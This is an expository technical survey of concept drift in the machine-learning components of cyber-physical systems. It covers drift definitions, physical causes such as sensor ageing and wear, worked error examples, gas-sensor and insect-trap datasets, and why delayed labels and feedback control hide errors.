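# Concept drift in the learned components of cyber-physical systems, and the difficulty of tracing its cause

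## Learned components in physical systems and the meaning of concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the statistical pattern that a machine-learning model relies on. A model fitted to last year's measurements reflects last year's conditions, so its predictions can go wrong when conditions change, even if the model stays the same. The problem arises wherever models stay in service for long, including in fraud detection, medical monitoring and industry. In cyber-physical systems, software senses and acts on physical equipment such as a water network, a drone or a heating plant. A wrong prediction in such a system can lead to a wrong action, and the change that caused it may have started in any of the system's many parts.

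*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of how cyber-physical systems fail, divides them into a physical process, sensors, a controller, actuators and the communication network that joins them. The state x of the process evolves as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where k is the time step, u is the controller's command and w represents disturbances. The sensors produce readings y(k) = h(x(k), v(k)), where v is measurement noise. The controller estimates the state from these readings and computes the next command. This forms a closed loop in which measurements determine actions that change later measurements. Wear can alter f and miscalibration can alter h while the software keeps computing as before.

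### What learned components do

A learned component of a cyber-physical system is a part whose behaviour comes from data through machine learning. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) describes one for a remotely operated vehicle that buries power cables at offshore wind farms. Water jets at the front loosen the seabed, and a guide at the rear pushes the cable into the loosened soil. If the force on the cable passes a safety limit, the guide retracts. The cable may then end up too shallow, and the crew may need a costly second pass.

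Once a second, sensors on the vehicle report readings such as track speed, jet pressure, depth and load on the guide, under roughly 650 data tags. The learned model, a logistic regression that fits into 32 kilobytes on a microcontroller, uses such readings to estimate the probability of a harmful load peak up to three minutes ahead. The operator on the ship above can then slow the vehicle. In this loop the operator is the controller, the tracks and jets are the actuators, and the seabed and cable are the physical process. The three-minute limit arises because the front tools sit about 15 metres ahead of the guide, and at 250 metres an hour the guide takes about 3.6 minutes to reach the soil they have just worked.

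Soil varies from cable to cable, so Scaramuzza and Tamburri always trained the model on earlier cables and tested it on the next one. It reached an AUC of 0.84, which means that when it compared a moment before a peak with a moment not followed by one, it assigned the higher risk to the first 84% of the time. The test used recorded campaigns, and nobody used the model's predictions to steer a vehicle.

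Learned components can do more than advise an operator. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) describes roles more directly involved in control. A neural network can model the physical process from recorded data, which saves engineers some of the work of deriving equations. It can tune the parameters of a conventional controller, either once for typical scenarios or continuously during operation. It can also replace the controller. The paper's eight simulated case studies include a wind turbine, a chemical reactor and a car's adaptive cruise control. The cruise controller takes the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed as inputs and outputs a command, which affects the next distance reading. The conventional version predicts the motion of both cars from an explicit model, while the learned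 version acquires its strategy by trial and error and contains no such model for an engineer to inspect.

### Changes in the joint distribution

Write X for the inputs of a model and Y for the quantity it predicts. For the trenching vehicle, X holds the readings and the soil data, and Y is 1 if a load peak follows and 0 if none does. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. Concept drift occurs when this distribution differs between two times t and s, so that P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_s(X, Y). The distribution is a product of two factors,

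P_t(X, Y) = P_t(Y|X) · P_t(X),

and either factor can change. A change in P(X) alone is virtual drift, also known as covariate shift: the inputs come in different proportions, but a given input still means what it meant before. A change in P(Y|X) is real drift: the same input now goes with different outcomes.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the vehicle spends 80 per cent of its time in loose sand, where the chance of a peak is 2 per cent, and the rest in dense sand, where it is 10 per cent. Peaks then occur 3.6 per cent of the time. On the next cable, half of the route is dense sand, and the rate rises to 6 per cent. This is virtual drift, because the chance of a peak in each soil has not changed. Suppose instead that the mix of soils stays the same, but the jet nozzles have worn, no sensor measures the wear, and the chance of a peak in dense sand has risen to 22 per cent.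 This is real drift. The overall rate is again 6 per cent, so a crew that only counted peaks could not tell whether the nozzles had worn or the route had become harder.

Definitions of drift vary. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a literature review, reserves "real drift" for cases in which P(X) stays the same. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, drop that condition and use "mixed drift" when both P(X) and P(Y|X) change. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), which deals with computer models that run alongside a particular machine, defines concept drift as a change in P(Y|X). The broad definition, a change in the joint distribution of X and Y, suits physical plant better because engineers often notice a change long before they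 know which factor caused it.

Evidence for real drift can be indirect. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports on anomaly detection in SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. A model trained on data from 2017 failed on data from July and December 2019. Recalibration kept false alarms at their intended rate on the 2019 data, but the recalibrated model no longer detected anomalies properly. The paper interprets this as indirect evidence of real drift, which it attributes to changes in the testbed's configuration. This inference is plausible, but a failed recalibration cannot by itself show what changed in the testbed between 2017 and 2019.

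Virtual drift leaves the relation between inputs and outputs unchanged, but its effect on a model depends on the model's type. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows when a single model can perform well on two stretches of data. Virtual drift never rules this out for decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, but it can for linear regression with squared error. A straight line only approximates a curved relation, and the best line depends on where the data lie, so one fitted to a pump's output at low speeds fits poorly at high speeds even though the pump is the same. The result concerns what a type of model can represent. Even a decision tree has no information about a range of inputs that its training data never covered. The paper also points out that a fixed model's error can rise while it remains the best model available,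 for instance when the ground becomes less predictable, and that the best model can change while the old one's error stays level.

### How drift unfolds

Abrupt drift happens at one moment. If a technician swaps a pressure sensor for one with a different calibration, the distribution changes from the next reading on. *CaDrift* (2026) defines incremental drift as a slight shift in the distribution at every step. Scale building up in a heat exchanger would cause this kind of drift. The paper defines gradual drift as a period during which data arrive from both the old distribution and the new. The distribution at time t is then P_t = (1 − a(t)) · P_old + a(t) · P_new, where the weight a(t) climbs from 0 to 1 in the simplest case. A valve that jams on one stroke in fifty in spring and on every second stroke by autumn is partway through such a transition.

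Drift can also recur. Heating demand returns to a similar pattern each winter, and *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of public transport on weekdays and weekends.

The line between gradual and incremental drift is not sharp. Khan and Sadaoui list the slow decay of machinery under gradual drift, although wear that adds up hour by hour better fits the definition of incremental drift. *Robust Stream Classification* does not distinguish between the two. It is often enough to separate abrupt drift, which happens at one moment, from gradual drift in the broad sense, which builds up over a long period.

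Comparing two time windows can miss recurring drift. Sunday's traffic differs from Monday's, but one week may look like the next. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) gives the extreme case of a reading whose mean follows a sine wave. Two windows that each span a whole number of periods contain the same distribution, so comparing them reveals no drift, although the distribution is changing all the time.

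### Drift as dependence between data and time

Hinder and colleagues get round the choice of windows with a different definition. Attach to each sample X the time T of its arrival, and treat T as a random variable as well. Drift exists exactly when X and T are statistically dependent. There is no drift if, for every set of values A and every period W,

P(X in A, T in W) = P(X in A) · P(T in W).

A set of sensor readings contains drift exactly when knowing a reading helps in guessing its date. For example, there is drift if a high temperature suggests an August date.

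For example, suppose half of a plant's pressure readings date from January and half from June. Ten per cent of the January readings and 30 per cent of the June readings exceed a given level, which makes 20 per cent overall. If data and time were independent, June readings above that level would make up 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent, of all readings. They make up 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent, so the distribution has drifted.

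The two definitions agree. If the distribution is the same at all times, the probability of A does not depend on the period, and the product rule follows. Conversely, if the product rule holds for every period, however short, the distribution within each period equals the overall one, so no two periods can differ. The only exceptions are moments so brief that no sample ever falls in them. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) explain why the definition leaves these out in their survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*. Under the older wording, which looks only at the samples in hand, two recordings of the same process at different sampling rates could lead to opposite conclusions about whether it drifts.

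The same idea applies to labelled data, where a label is the true value of Y. Drift in the joint distribution means that the pair (X, Y) depends on T. Real drift means that Y still depends on T once X is known. For example, the date still helps to predict a load peak even when the soil and all the readings are known. T need not be clock time. In *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025) also let it stand for a location or a piece of equipment, so comparing two factories takes the same form as comparing two years. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) applies the definition to single samples. A value x belongs to the drifting part of the data if knowing x changes the probability distribution over dates, or P(T|X = x) ≠ P(T).

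The theory assumes that samples are independent of each other, which is a weakness for physical systems, where the temperature of a tank at noon is close to its temperature a minute before. In *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) construct a signal that starts at +1 or −1 on a coin toss and switches sign once, at a random moment. Across many runs, the signal is at −1 with probability one half at every instant, so time-series analysis would class it as stationary, meaning that its distribution never changes. Yet every run contains an obvious jump. An engineer has only one history of a water network, so an average over hypothetical runs is of little use. A longer window does not help, because it includes more drift along with more data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer propose judging the single recorded run by a property they call consistency. Independence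 of data and time is therefore an idealisation for raw readings taken every second.

### The problem of tracing a change

None of these definitions mentions a cause. Dated readings can establish that something changed, and the worn nozzles and the harder route would both count as drift. Shadab and Salado (2020) raised the question of causes specifically for cyber-physical systems in *Towards an Interface Description Template for Reusing AI-enabled Systems*, a paper on what engineers should document before they reuse a learned component. They define drift by its effect, as changes that make a model built on old data inconsistent with new data. This is narrower than the definition by distributions, since a shift in P(X) that left the model as accurate as before would not count.

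Shadab and Salado argue that small, frequent software updates to a system in service can add up to a significant departure from its original design and may change how it encodes data. A component trained on the old encoding may appear to work well with the new one but still behave unexpectedly. For example, a firmware update might average a vibration signal over ten seconds instead of one. The readings would stay in their normal range, but the short spikes would disappear. A conventional part can signal a malfunction, and engineers can predict its failure rate, but a learned component might keep operating with undesired outputs, so engineers may discover the failure late. They add that tracing a change back to the component's learning task in a cyber-physical system "could be challenging".

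Their account of change gives part of the reason. Each change has an agent that triggers it, a mechanism that moves the system from one state to another, and an effect. Engineers may or may not know each of these, which makes eight combinations, and they know all three in only one. Someone who notices that predictions have become worse has observed only part of the effect.

Shadab and Salado rely on reasoning and report no experiment. They describe their paper as ongoing work and take their definition of drift from a 2004 survey. They claim that drift can emerge slowly, that a learned component may fail without any signal, and that the cause is hard to trace. One of these claims could be true without the others.

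The trenching study bears on the last of them. Scaramuzza and Tamburri found that the vehicle's data mixed "depth" and "elevation" as vertical references, an encoding fault of the sort Shadab and Salado had in mind, and they had to standardize these references before they could train any models. The experts they interviewed also expected faster driving to cause load peaks, but in the fitted models the effect of speed fluctuated around zero. They suggest, but did not separately test, that crews speed up only where the ground is easy, or adjust the jets beforehand, so the records hardly show the danger of speed. If they are right, a crew with different habits could change the relation between speed and peaks even if the vehicle and the seabed stayed the same, and no sensor on the vehicle measures the crew's habits.

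## How physical change makes a trained model wrong

The habits of the trenching crew affect the outcome but are missing from the model's inputs. Physical systems contain many such conditions. Write Z for one of them, such as the wear of a pump or the temperature of the air. The relation that a model learns is an average over the values of Z that occurred in the training period:

P_t(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X, Z = z) · P_t(Z = z|X).

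The first factor, P(Y|X, Z), describes how the equipment behaves in a given condition, and it can stay the same for years. But as pumps wear, high values of Z become more common, which changes the average and causes real drift. If the model took a sensor's measurement of the wear as an input, the same change would be virtual drift, because P(Y|X, Z) would be unchanged. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) calls information missing from the model's inputs hidden context. Whether wear or weather causes real or virtual drift therefore depends partly on which sensors the engineers fitted.

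### Physical sources of drift

A sensor can age while the quantity it measures stays the same. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* (2026) explains how this happens in metal-oxide gas sensors, which contain a film of a material such as tin dioxide, kept at 200 to 500 °C. Oxygen from the air settles on the hot film and traps electrons, which raises the film's resistance. A gas such as ethanol reacts with the oxygen and frees the electrons, so the resistance falls. Over months and years, the heat makes the grains of the film grow, which leaves less surface for the reaction. Sulphur compounds and silicone vapours also bind permanently to the surface and block it. The same gas then produces a different reading, so P(X|Y), the distribution of readings for a given true state, changes. This usually changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). This ageing is gradual, though a single heavy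 exposure to silicone could damage a sensor quickly. The sensors in an array drift at different rates and in different directions, so a single correction does not work for all of them.

Mechanical wear alters the physical process. Bulusu describes how valves stick, motors lose torque, and play in a joint creates a dead zone in which small commands have no effect. For a model that predicts movement from commands, P(Y|X) changes because the same command now produces less movement. The change is mostly gradual, and a controller may mask it for a while by issuing stronger commands. But a worn part can also break suddenly. Other changes are quick and reversible. When a drone picks up a load, its inertia changes and its controller needs new settings. Bulusu notes that the drone becomes unstable if the firmware keeps the old ones.

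Weather and season affect both equipment and sensors. A cold month is mainly virtual drift if the model receives temperature as an input, but it can be real drift if the model does not. An electronic nose is an array of gas sensors whose combined response identifies a smell. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* tracked one from 2009 to 2017. The array's resistance drifted slowly before eventually levelling off, and it also varied in clear yearly and daily cycles, with no comparable weekly cycle. A single record can therefore contain both gradual ageing and recurring weather effects.

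Weather changes are usually gradual, but gaps in the data can make them look abrupt. Souza and colleagues give the example of a trap that records mosquitoes as they fly past. The species they studied stops flying around dawn and resumes at dusk, and the air may be much warmer or cooler by then. Without timestamps, two consecutive recordings would seem to show a sudden change in the insects' flight.

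New demand changes how people use the equipment. Suppose a pumping station that served offices now also serves a block of flats, so flow is high in the evening. For a model that predicts motor temperature from flow and pump speed, this is virtual drift, because high flow is more common but heats the motor as before. For a model that predicts flow from the hour and the outdoor temperature, it is real drift, because flow at eight in the evening is now higher. The change is abrupt if all the residents arrive at once and gradual if they arrive over a year.

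Demand can also change P(Y) while each class of item looks the same as before. Souza and colleagues call this prior probability shift. For example, a sorting line might receive a larger share of damaged parts than it used to. If damaged and sound parts can give the same reading, P(Y|X) also changes, because that reading is now more likely to come from a damaged part.

Maintenance usually causes abrupt drift. A new bearing changes the process, and a cleaned or replaced sensor changes the measurement. If the part returns to its original condition, the drift is recurring. A model fitted to data from worn equipment can become less accurate when the equipment improves. For example, a model trained on the weak response of a clogged valve will underestimate the response of a clean one.

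A software update of the kind Shadab and Salado warned about changes the data even if nothing physical has changed. If the new software reports g(x) where the old software reported x, a given number now stands for a different physical state, so P(X) and P(Y|X) usually both change. The change is abrupt on one machine, but in a fleet that updates over several weeks, the pooled data mix old and new encodings, which fits the definition of gradual drift. A change in sampling frequency can also make a stable controller unstable, as Bulusu notes. Some commercial gas sensors now correct their own readings on the chip, according to the 2026 review, so new firmware could change the readings even if the air stays the same.

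### How a sensor offset becomes an error

A small calculation shows how such a change reaches the model's output. Suppose a sensor gives readings distributed as N(0,1) for healthy machines and N(4,1) for worn ones, where N(m,1) is the normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. Both kinds of machine are equally common. The best alarm threshold is 2, where the two densities are equal. The sensor then ages and adds an offset d to every reading, while the threshold stays at 2. The average error is

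E(d) = ½ · [Φ(d − 2) + Φ(−d − 2)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term covers healthy machines that set off the alarm, and the second covers worn machines that the alarm misses.

| Offset d | Healthy machines that set off the alarm | Worn machines missed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
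| 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0.003% | 25.0% |

The error barely moves at first. At the best threshold, the two kinds of machine are equally likely to give a reading close to 2. A slight upward offset pushes some healthy machines over the threshold, but it also pushes over almost the same number of worn machines that the alarm would have missed. In terms of the density φ of the standard normal distribution, the slope of the error is

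E′(d) = ½ · [φ(2 − d) − φ(2 + d)],

which is zero at d = 0. The first-order effect vanishes, and for small offsets the error is about 2.3 per cent plus 5.4 percentage points times d². An offset of 0.1 adds only about one error in 1,850 machines. The first half unit of offset adds 1.4 percentage points, while the step from 1 to 2 adds 17.

This protection depends on the threshold being the best one. If an engineer had set it to 3 to reduce false alarms, the error would start at 8.0 per cent, and a downward offset of only 0.1 would raise it to 9.3 per cent.

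The offset causes real drift as well as a shift in P(X). A reading of 2 originally meant an even chance that the machine was worn, but with an offset of 1 the chance is 1.8 per cent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called changes in both factors rare, but Souza and colleagues see no reason to think so, since shifting all the readings by the same amount can change both.

An offset is also easy to repair, because moving the threshold to 2 + d brings the error back to 2.3 per cent. A loss of sensitivity is harder to correct. If the readings of worn machines centre on 2 instead of 4, and those of healthy machines do not change, the old threshold gives an error of 26 per cent, almost the same as with an offset of 2. The best new threshold, 1, reduces the error only to 16 per cent, because the readings of the two groups now overlap more.

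A change in P(Y) can leave the error rate unchanged. If only one machine in ten is worn, the threshold of 2 still gives an error rate of 2.3 per cent, because it is equally accurate for worn and unworn machines. But a threshold of about 2.55 would now lower the error rate to 1.2 per cent.

### Three years of gas-sensor readings

The main long-term evidence on sensor ageing comes from a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego. Alexander Vergara and colleagues exposed the same 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases (ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene) over 36 months and reported the results in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012). The data contain 13,910 measurements in ten batches ordered by date. Each measurement consists of 128 numbers, eight from each sensor, and the task is to identify the gas from them. A computer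 controlled the doses, so the true label of every measurement is known.

The gases were easy to tell apart within any short period. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) lists accuracies between 98.9 and 100 per cent for classifiers trained and tested within the same batch, for each of the first nine batches. The sensors therefore still provided enough information to identify the gases after 30 months, although the pattern for each gas had changed.

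Classifiers trained on early batches did much worse on later ones. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) reports results for a support vector machine, a standard method that draws boundaries between classes. In one test it was trained only on batch 1, and in another on the batch just before the one it was tested on.

| Test batch | Months | Accuracy, trained on batch 1 | Accuracy, trained on the previous batch |
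|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–10 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 11–13 | 61% | 88% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 16 | 18% | 56% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 28% | 43% |
| 7 | 21 | 29% | 84% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 20% | 92% |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 34% | 63% |
| 10 | 36 | 34% | 23% |

Random guessing among six gases would be correct about 17 per cent of the time. The decline is large but uneven, as the classifier from batch 1 did worst in month 16 and somewhat better in month 36. Part of the loss comes from the model, since a variant designed to bridge differences between datasets identified 75 per cent of batch 5, compared with 18 per cent for the ordinary classifier. Training on recent data usually helped, but not for the last batch, which followed a gap of five months.

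The scores of other methods fall similarly by batch 10. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) trained several models on the first two batches. The ensemble of Vergara and colleagues, which combines classifiers from different periods, scored 87.8 per cent on batch 3 and 39.7 per cent on batch 10. A neural network scored 98.6 and 47.3 per cent on the same batches.

These figures reflect more than ageing. *Using context to adapt to sensor drift* (2020) notes that the experimenters also exposed the sensors to other chemicals between batches. The mix of gases varied too. Batches 3, 4 and 5 contain no toluene, while 20 per cent of batch 6 is toluene. A classifier trained on batch 5 alone would therefore get at least 20 per cent of batch 6 wrong even if the sensors had not aged. Its actual error was 57 per cent, so the missing toluene explains only part of the error.

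Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, showed that shuffling data before dividing it into training and test sets can hide the effect of drift. Shuffling places examples from every period in the training data, so the model never has to deal with a later state of the sensors. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's identifications that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect model. A support vector machine scored 0.98 when they shuffled all ten batches, but 0.43 when they trained it on batches 1 to 5 and tested it on batches 6 to 10. The 2012 ensemble fell from 0.98 to 0.29. The best new model, an automatically chosen combination made up mostly of random forests, scored 0.99 on shuffled data and 0.76 on later batches.

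Dividing the data by date does not isolate the effect of sensor ageing, because toluene makes up about 2 per cent of the first five batches and 17 per cent of the last five. The later scores therefore reflect scarce training examples of toluene as well as altered sensors. The comparison is still strong evidence against shuffled tests.

Researchers also disagree about whether ageing is predictable. Schaller and colleagues assume that a model can learn much of it from early batches and extrapolate. They cite a classifier with straight boundaries that reached an accuracy of 0.97 on shuffled data, against 0.98 for one with curved boundaries. This shows that the gases remain separable when all periods are pooled, but it is weak evidence of how the sensors change from one month to the next. The 2015 paper argues instead that the drift is too irregular to correct the readings directly.

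Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, tested a network on the same data that adjusts itself after every reading without labels. They report higher accuracy than the 2012 ensemble, especially in the middle and later batches. However, the accuracy they give for each method is for the gas it recognised best, which does not show how well the network separates all six. According to the 2026 review, the field relies too heavily on this one dataset, which comes from a single device in a laboratory and contains gases that are fairly easy to distinguish.

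### Newer recordings and a field case

Few other datasets cover a long period, and the best-known one, from a wind tunnel, has serious flaws according to *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021). Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) therefore recorded a new dataset, described in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*. They used a commercial electronic nose with 62 tin-oxide nanowire sensors and made 700 recordings over 12 months. The samples contained ethanol, diacetyl or 2-phenylethanol, and they measured them in the same order every day.

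Before each sample, the instrument passed clean, humidified air over the sensors. The true state at that moment is known, so a change in the reading must be a change in P(X|Y), which makes the dataset useful for studying drift. Wörner and colleagues found that the standard deviation of this baseline was between 0.4 and 1.2 per cent of its mean within a day, depending on the sensor, and between 26 and 41 per cent over the year.

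The two figures were almost unrelated across sensors, with a correlation of −0.08. A sensor that gives steady readings during a one-day acceptance test may therefore drift as much over a year as a less steady one. The temperature in the sensor chamber varied between 38 and 43 °C and the humidity between 70 and 82 per cent, so the drift is not purely due to ageing. Wörner and colleagues did not test how a classifier trained on the first months performs later. Some of the features they supply express the response relative to the day's baseline, so a large baseline shift need not cause an equally large error.

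The same problem is harder to measure outdoors. *Electronic Noses for Environmental Monitoring Applications* reports that De Vito and colleagues estimated benzene concentrations in outdoor air with errors of 2 to 6 per cent. The errors grew over time, which the review attributes to sensor drift. An experimenter in a laboratory can return to clean air to check the baseline, but at a monitoring station the weather and the mixture of other pollutants change along with the sensor. This attribution is therefore less certain than it would be for the San Diego data.

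### Temperature as a hidden condition

Souza and colleagues created INSECTS, a set of data streams in which the physical cause of the drift is known. The data come from an optical sensor for a mosquito trap meant to catch only certain species. Infrared light bounces between two mirrors and reaches a detector. An insect that flies through the light blocks part of it, and the flicker shows how fast its wings beat. A classifier uses the wingbeat rate and other features to identify the insect's species and sex.

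Temperature changes an insect's wing-beat frequency. Souza and colleagues kept insects in chambers and varied the temperature from 20 to 40 °C over about three months, which produced around a million recordings from 17 species. Most of the data streams use three mosquito species, with males and females as separate classes. Each recording has 33 features, and temperature is not among them.

The team created drift by arranging the recordings in order of temperature. In one stream the temperature climbs steadily from 20 to 40 °C. Another has five abrupt jumps at known positions, and others repeat cycles of warming or alternate for a time between 35 and 23 °C. A control stream puts all the recordings in random order and so contains no drift. Within each temperature the team drew recordings at random, which removed other influences such as the date. Most patterns come in two versions, one with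 balanced classes and one without, which brings the total to eleven streams. In the unbalanced versions the class proportions also change, so temperature is not the only source of drift.

In a separate test on females of two species, Souza and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it isn't given the temperature. They trained one classifier on recordings from six temperatures together and another classifier for each temperature. On average, the separate classifiers were right 90 per cent of the time and the pooled one 84 per cent. At 24 °C the separate classifier was right 86 per cent of the time and the pooled one 66 per cent, while at 28 °C there was no difference.

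The pooled classifier's training data included examples from 24 °C, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain its poor result there. The same wing beat can indicate one species in cool air and the other in warm air, and a classifier that is not given the temperature has to learn an average of the two relations. The two species' wing-beat frequencies overlapped by 36 per cent when all temperatures were pooled and by 23 per cent on average within a single temperature.

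Souza and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may consider the streams only partly real, because the recordings are in an artificial order. The recordings also lack timestamps. The causes of drift in the streams are known, as are the positions of the abrupt changes, but the streams do not show how fast such drift would develop in a trap outdoors.

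## Why the error surfaces late

Souza and colleagues knew where the abrupt changes in their streams were because they had inserted them. The operator of a water network or a drone doesn't have this information, and a drift may continue for months before anyone notices it. The detection delay is the time, or number of samples, between the start of a drift and the alarm. In a physical system it can be long because little evidence of the drift reaches the people and programs monitoring for it, or because the evidence arrives late.

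### Plausible outputs

A simple range check can catch a broken wire in a pressure sensor, because the sensor may then send a value outside its possible range, but the check is of little use on a learned component. The trenching vehicle's logistic regression converts the weighted sum of its inputs into a probability between 0 and 1, so its output stays in range whether or not the nozzles have worn. For this reason, Shadab and Salado expected engineers to discover such failures late.

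The model's confidence may not fall either. Take the alarm for worn machines from the previous section, where readings follow N(0,1) for healthy machines and N(4,1) for worn ones. A model that has learned these distributions correctly gives a reading x the probability

P(worn | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(8 − 4x)).

Now the sensor adds 1 to every reading. When it reads 2.9, the model gives a 97 per cent chance of wear. An accurate sensor would have read 1.9, so the correct figure is 40 per cent. The wrong output looks the same as a correct 97 per cent.

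Adding another model to watch for failures does not necessarily help. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) studies learned monitors that predict whether a robot's attempt at a task will fail. In one simulated attempt, the gripper's fingers had worn in a way that was not visible to the camera. A monitor that stayed fixed after training reached a peak score of 0.71, just below its alarm threshold of 0.73, and the attempt failed without an alarm. A monitor that kept learning in service raised the alarm after 3.5 seconds. The paper presents this episode as an illustration and does not claim it is typical, so it shows that such silent failures are possible but not how common they are.

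### Late and missing labels

A label can reveal an error that is not visible in the output, but only once the label arrives. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes labels that arrive immediately, after a delay, or never. The trenching vehicle's labels arrive within about three minutes, because by then a load peak has either followed or not. If a model predicts whether a pump will fail within six months, the label may take six months to arrive.

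Some labels also require human work. In *Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2025) study models that predict failures in large computer systems. They point out that engineers may have to label the data by hand once they understand the root cause of a failure. A drift detector that depends on these labels can't use them until engineers have diagnosed the failure. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, true values are often unavailable during operation, so engineers watch for changes in the inputs and predictions instead. This monitoring can miss real drift, which can leave both unchanged.

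In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) measured how late labels affect a detector that compares a reference period with recent data and reports changes in P(X) (virtual drift) and P(Y|X) (real drift) separately. With prompt labels, it detected real drift after 1,300 samples. When the labels came 1,000 samples late, detection took 2,300 samples, and when they came 2,000 samples late, it took 3,300, so each sample of label delay added one sample of detection delay. For a model that makes one prediction an hour, 2,000 samples are about 83 days. Late labels did not slow the detection of virtual drift, which uses only the inputs. These results come from artificial streams with fixed delays, whereas delays in a plant would vary with inspection schedules.

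Long delays cause another problem if the relation keeps changing in the meantime. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay Δ by the drift's duration W to get the ratio ρ = Δ/W. For a drift that takes 10,000 samples, a delay of 2,500 gives ρ = 0.25, and the label arrives before the new relation has fully replaced the old one. A delay of 20,000 gives ρ = 2, and the relation that produced the label no longer holds when the label arrives. An engineer who retrains on the latest labels then fits the model to past conditions. After an abrupt change, this happens with any delay.

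Detecting the error also takes many labels, because a small sensor offset raises the error rate only slightly. In the example of the worn machines, with an offset of 0.5, the rise equals three standard errors only after about 1,060 machines have been labelled. The standard error is the typical random deviation of the measured rate.

The labels that do arrive may be misleading. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that error-based detectors calculate their statistics only from verified cases. This introduces a bias if the model's own decision determines which cases get a label. Suppose that a maintenance crew opens only the machines that the model flags, and 97.7 per cent of those are worn. Then the sensor drifts downwards by 1 unit, and the figure rises to 99.8 per cent. The crew sees fewer false alarms, but the model now misses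 16 per cent of the worn machines, and its overall error has risen from 2.3 to 8.0 per cent. The crew discovers the missed machines only when they break down.

In a closed loop, a correct response to a warning can even make it impossible to label the warning as true or false. If the operator of the trenching vehicle slows down after a warning and no load peak follows, nobody knows whether the warning was false or the slower speed prevented the peak.

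### Compensation by the control loop

A thermostat increases the heating when the temperature falls below its set point. *Physical AI* (2026) uses this example to explain negative feedback, in which a controller acts to reduce the measured deviation from a target. Because the controller relies on the measurement, it responds the same way to a cold room and to a thermometer that reads too low.

Suppose a controller holds the measured temperature of a water tank at 60 °C in surroundings at 20 °C, and the sensor slowly drifts until it reads 2 °C low. Each time the reading slips below 60 °C, the controller adds heat until it returns, so the water ends up at 62 °C while the temperature log still shows 60 °C. The heater has to replace the heat the tank loses, which is proportional to the temperature difference between the water and its surroundings. This difference has grown from 40 to 42 °C, so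 the only trace of the fault in the recorded data is a 5 per cent rise in heater power.

For example, a learned component that uses the temperature reading to predict how fast a chemical in the tank breaks down would now be wrong. The chemical breaks down at the rate for 62 °C, but the model receives a reading of 60 °C. This is real concept drift, even though the distribution of the model's input has not changed.

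*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same effect in an electrolyzer, which uses electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. If the control law does not account for a fault in the current sensor, the measured current converges to the set value, but the true current does not.

How much of a fault remains visible depends on the loop gain L, the factor by which the controller and the equipment together amplify a deviation before feeding it back. For a simple linear loop in its steady state, a sensor offset b changes the reading and the true value by

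change in reading = b / (1 + L),  change in true value = −bL / (1 + L).

With L = 19, an offset of −2 °C lowers the reading by only 0.1 °C and raises the true temperature by 1.9 °C. The controller in the tank example keeps adjusting until the measured deviation is zero, which corresponds to an unlimited L in the steady state. Feedback also multiplies the effect of a disturbance in the process by 1/(1 + L). Tighter control therefore leaves less of either fault in the controlled reading.

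Esna Ashari and Feron (2018), in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, likewise state that feedback generally weakens a fault's effect and makes it harder to detect. In tests on a laboratory helicopter, they applied a horizontal force, put a small mass on one propeller and hung a heavy mass on the main arm. Their software detected all three faults. It received both the controller's commands and the sensor readings, so it could compare the helicopter's motion with the motion the commands should have produced. The faults were also abrupt, which made them easier to detect than slow wear.

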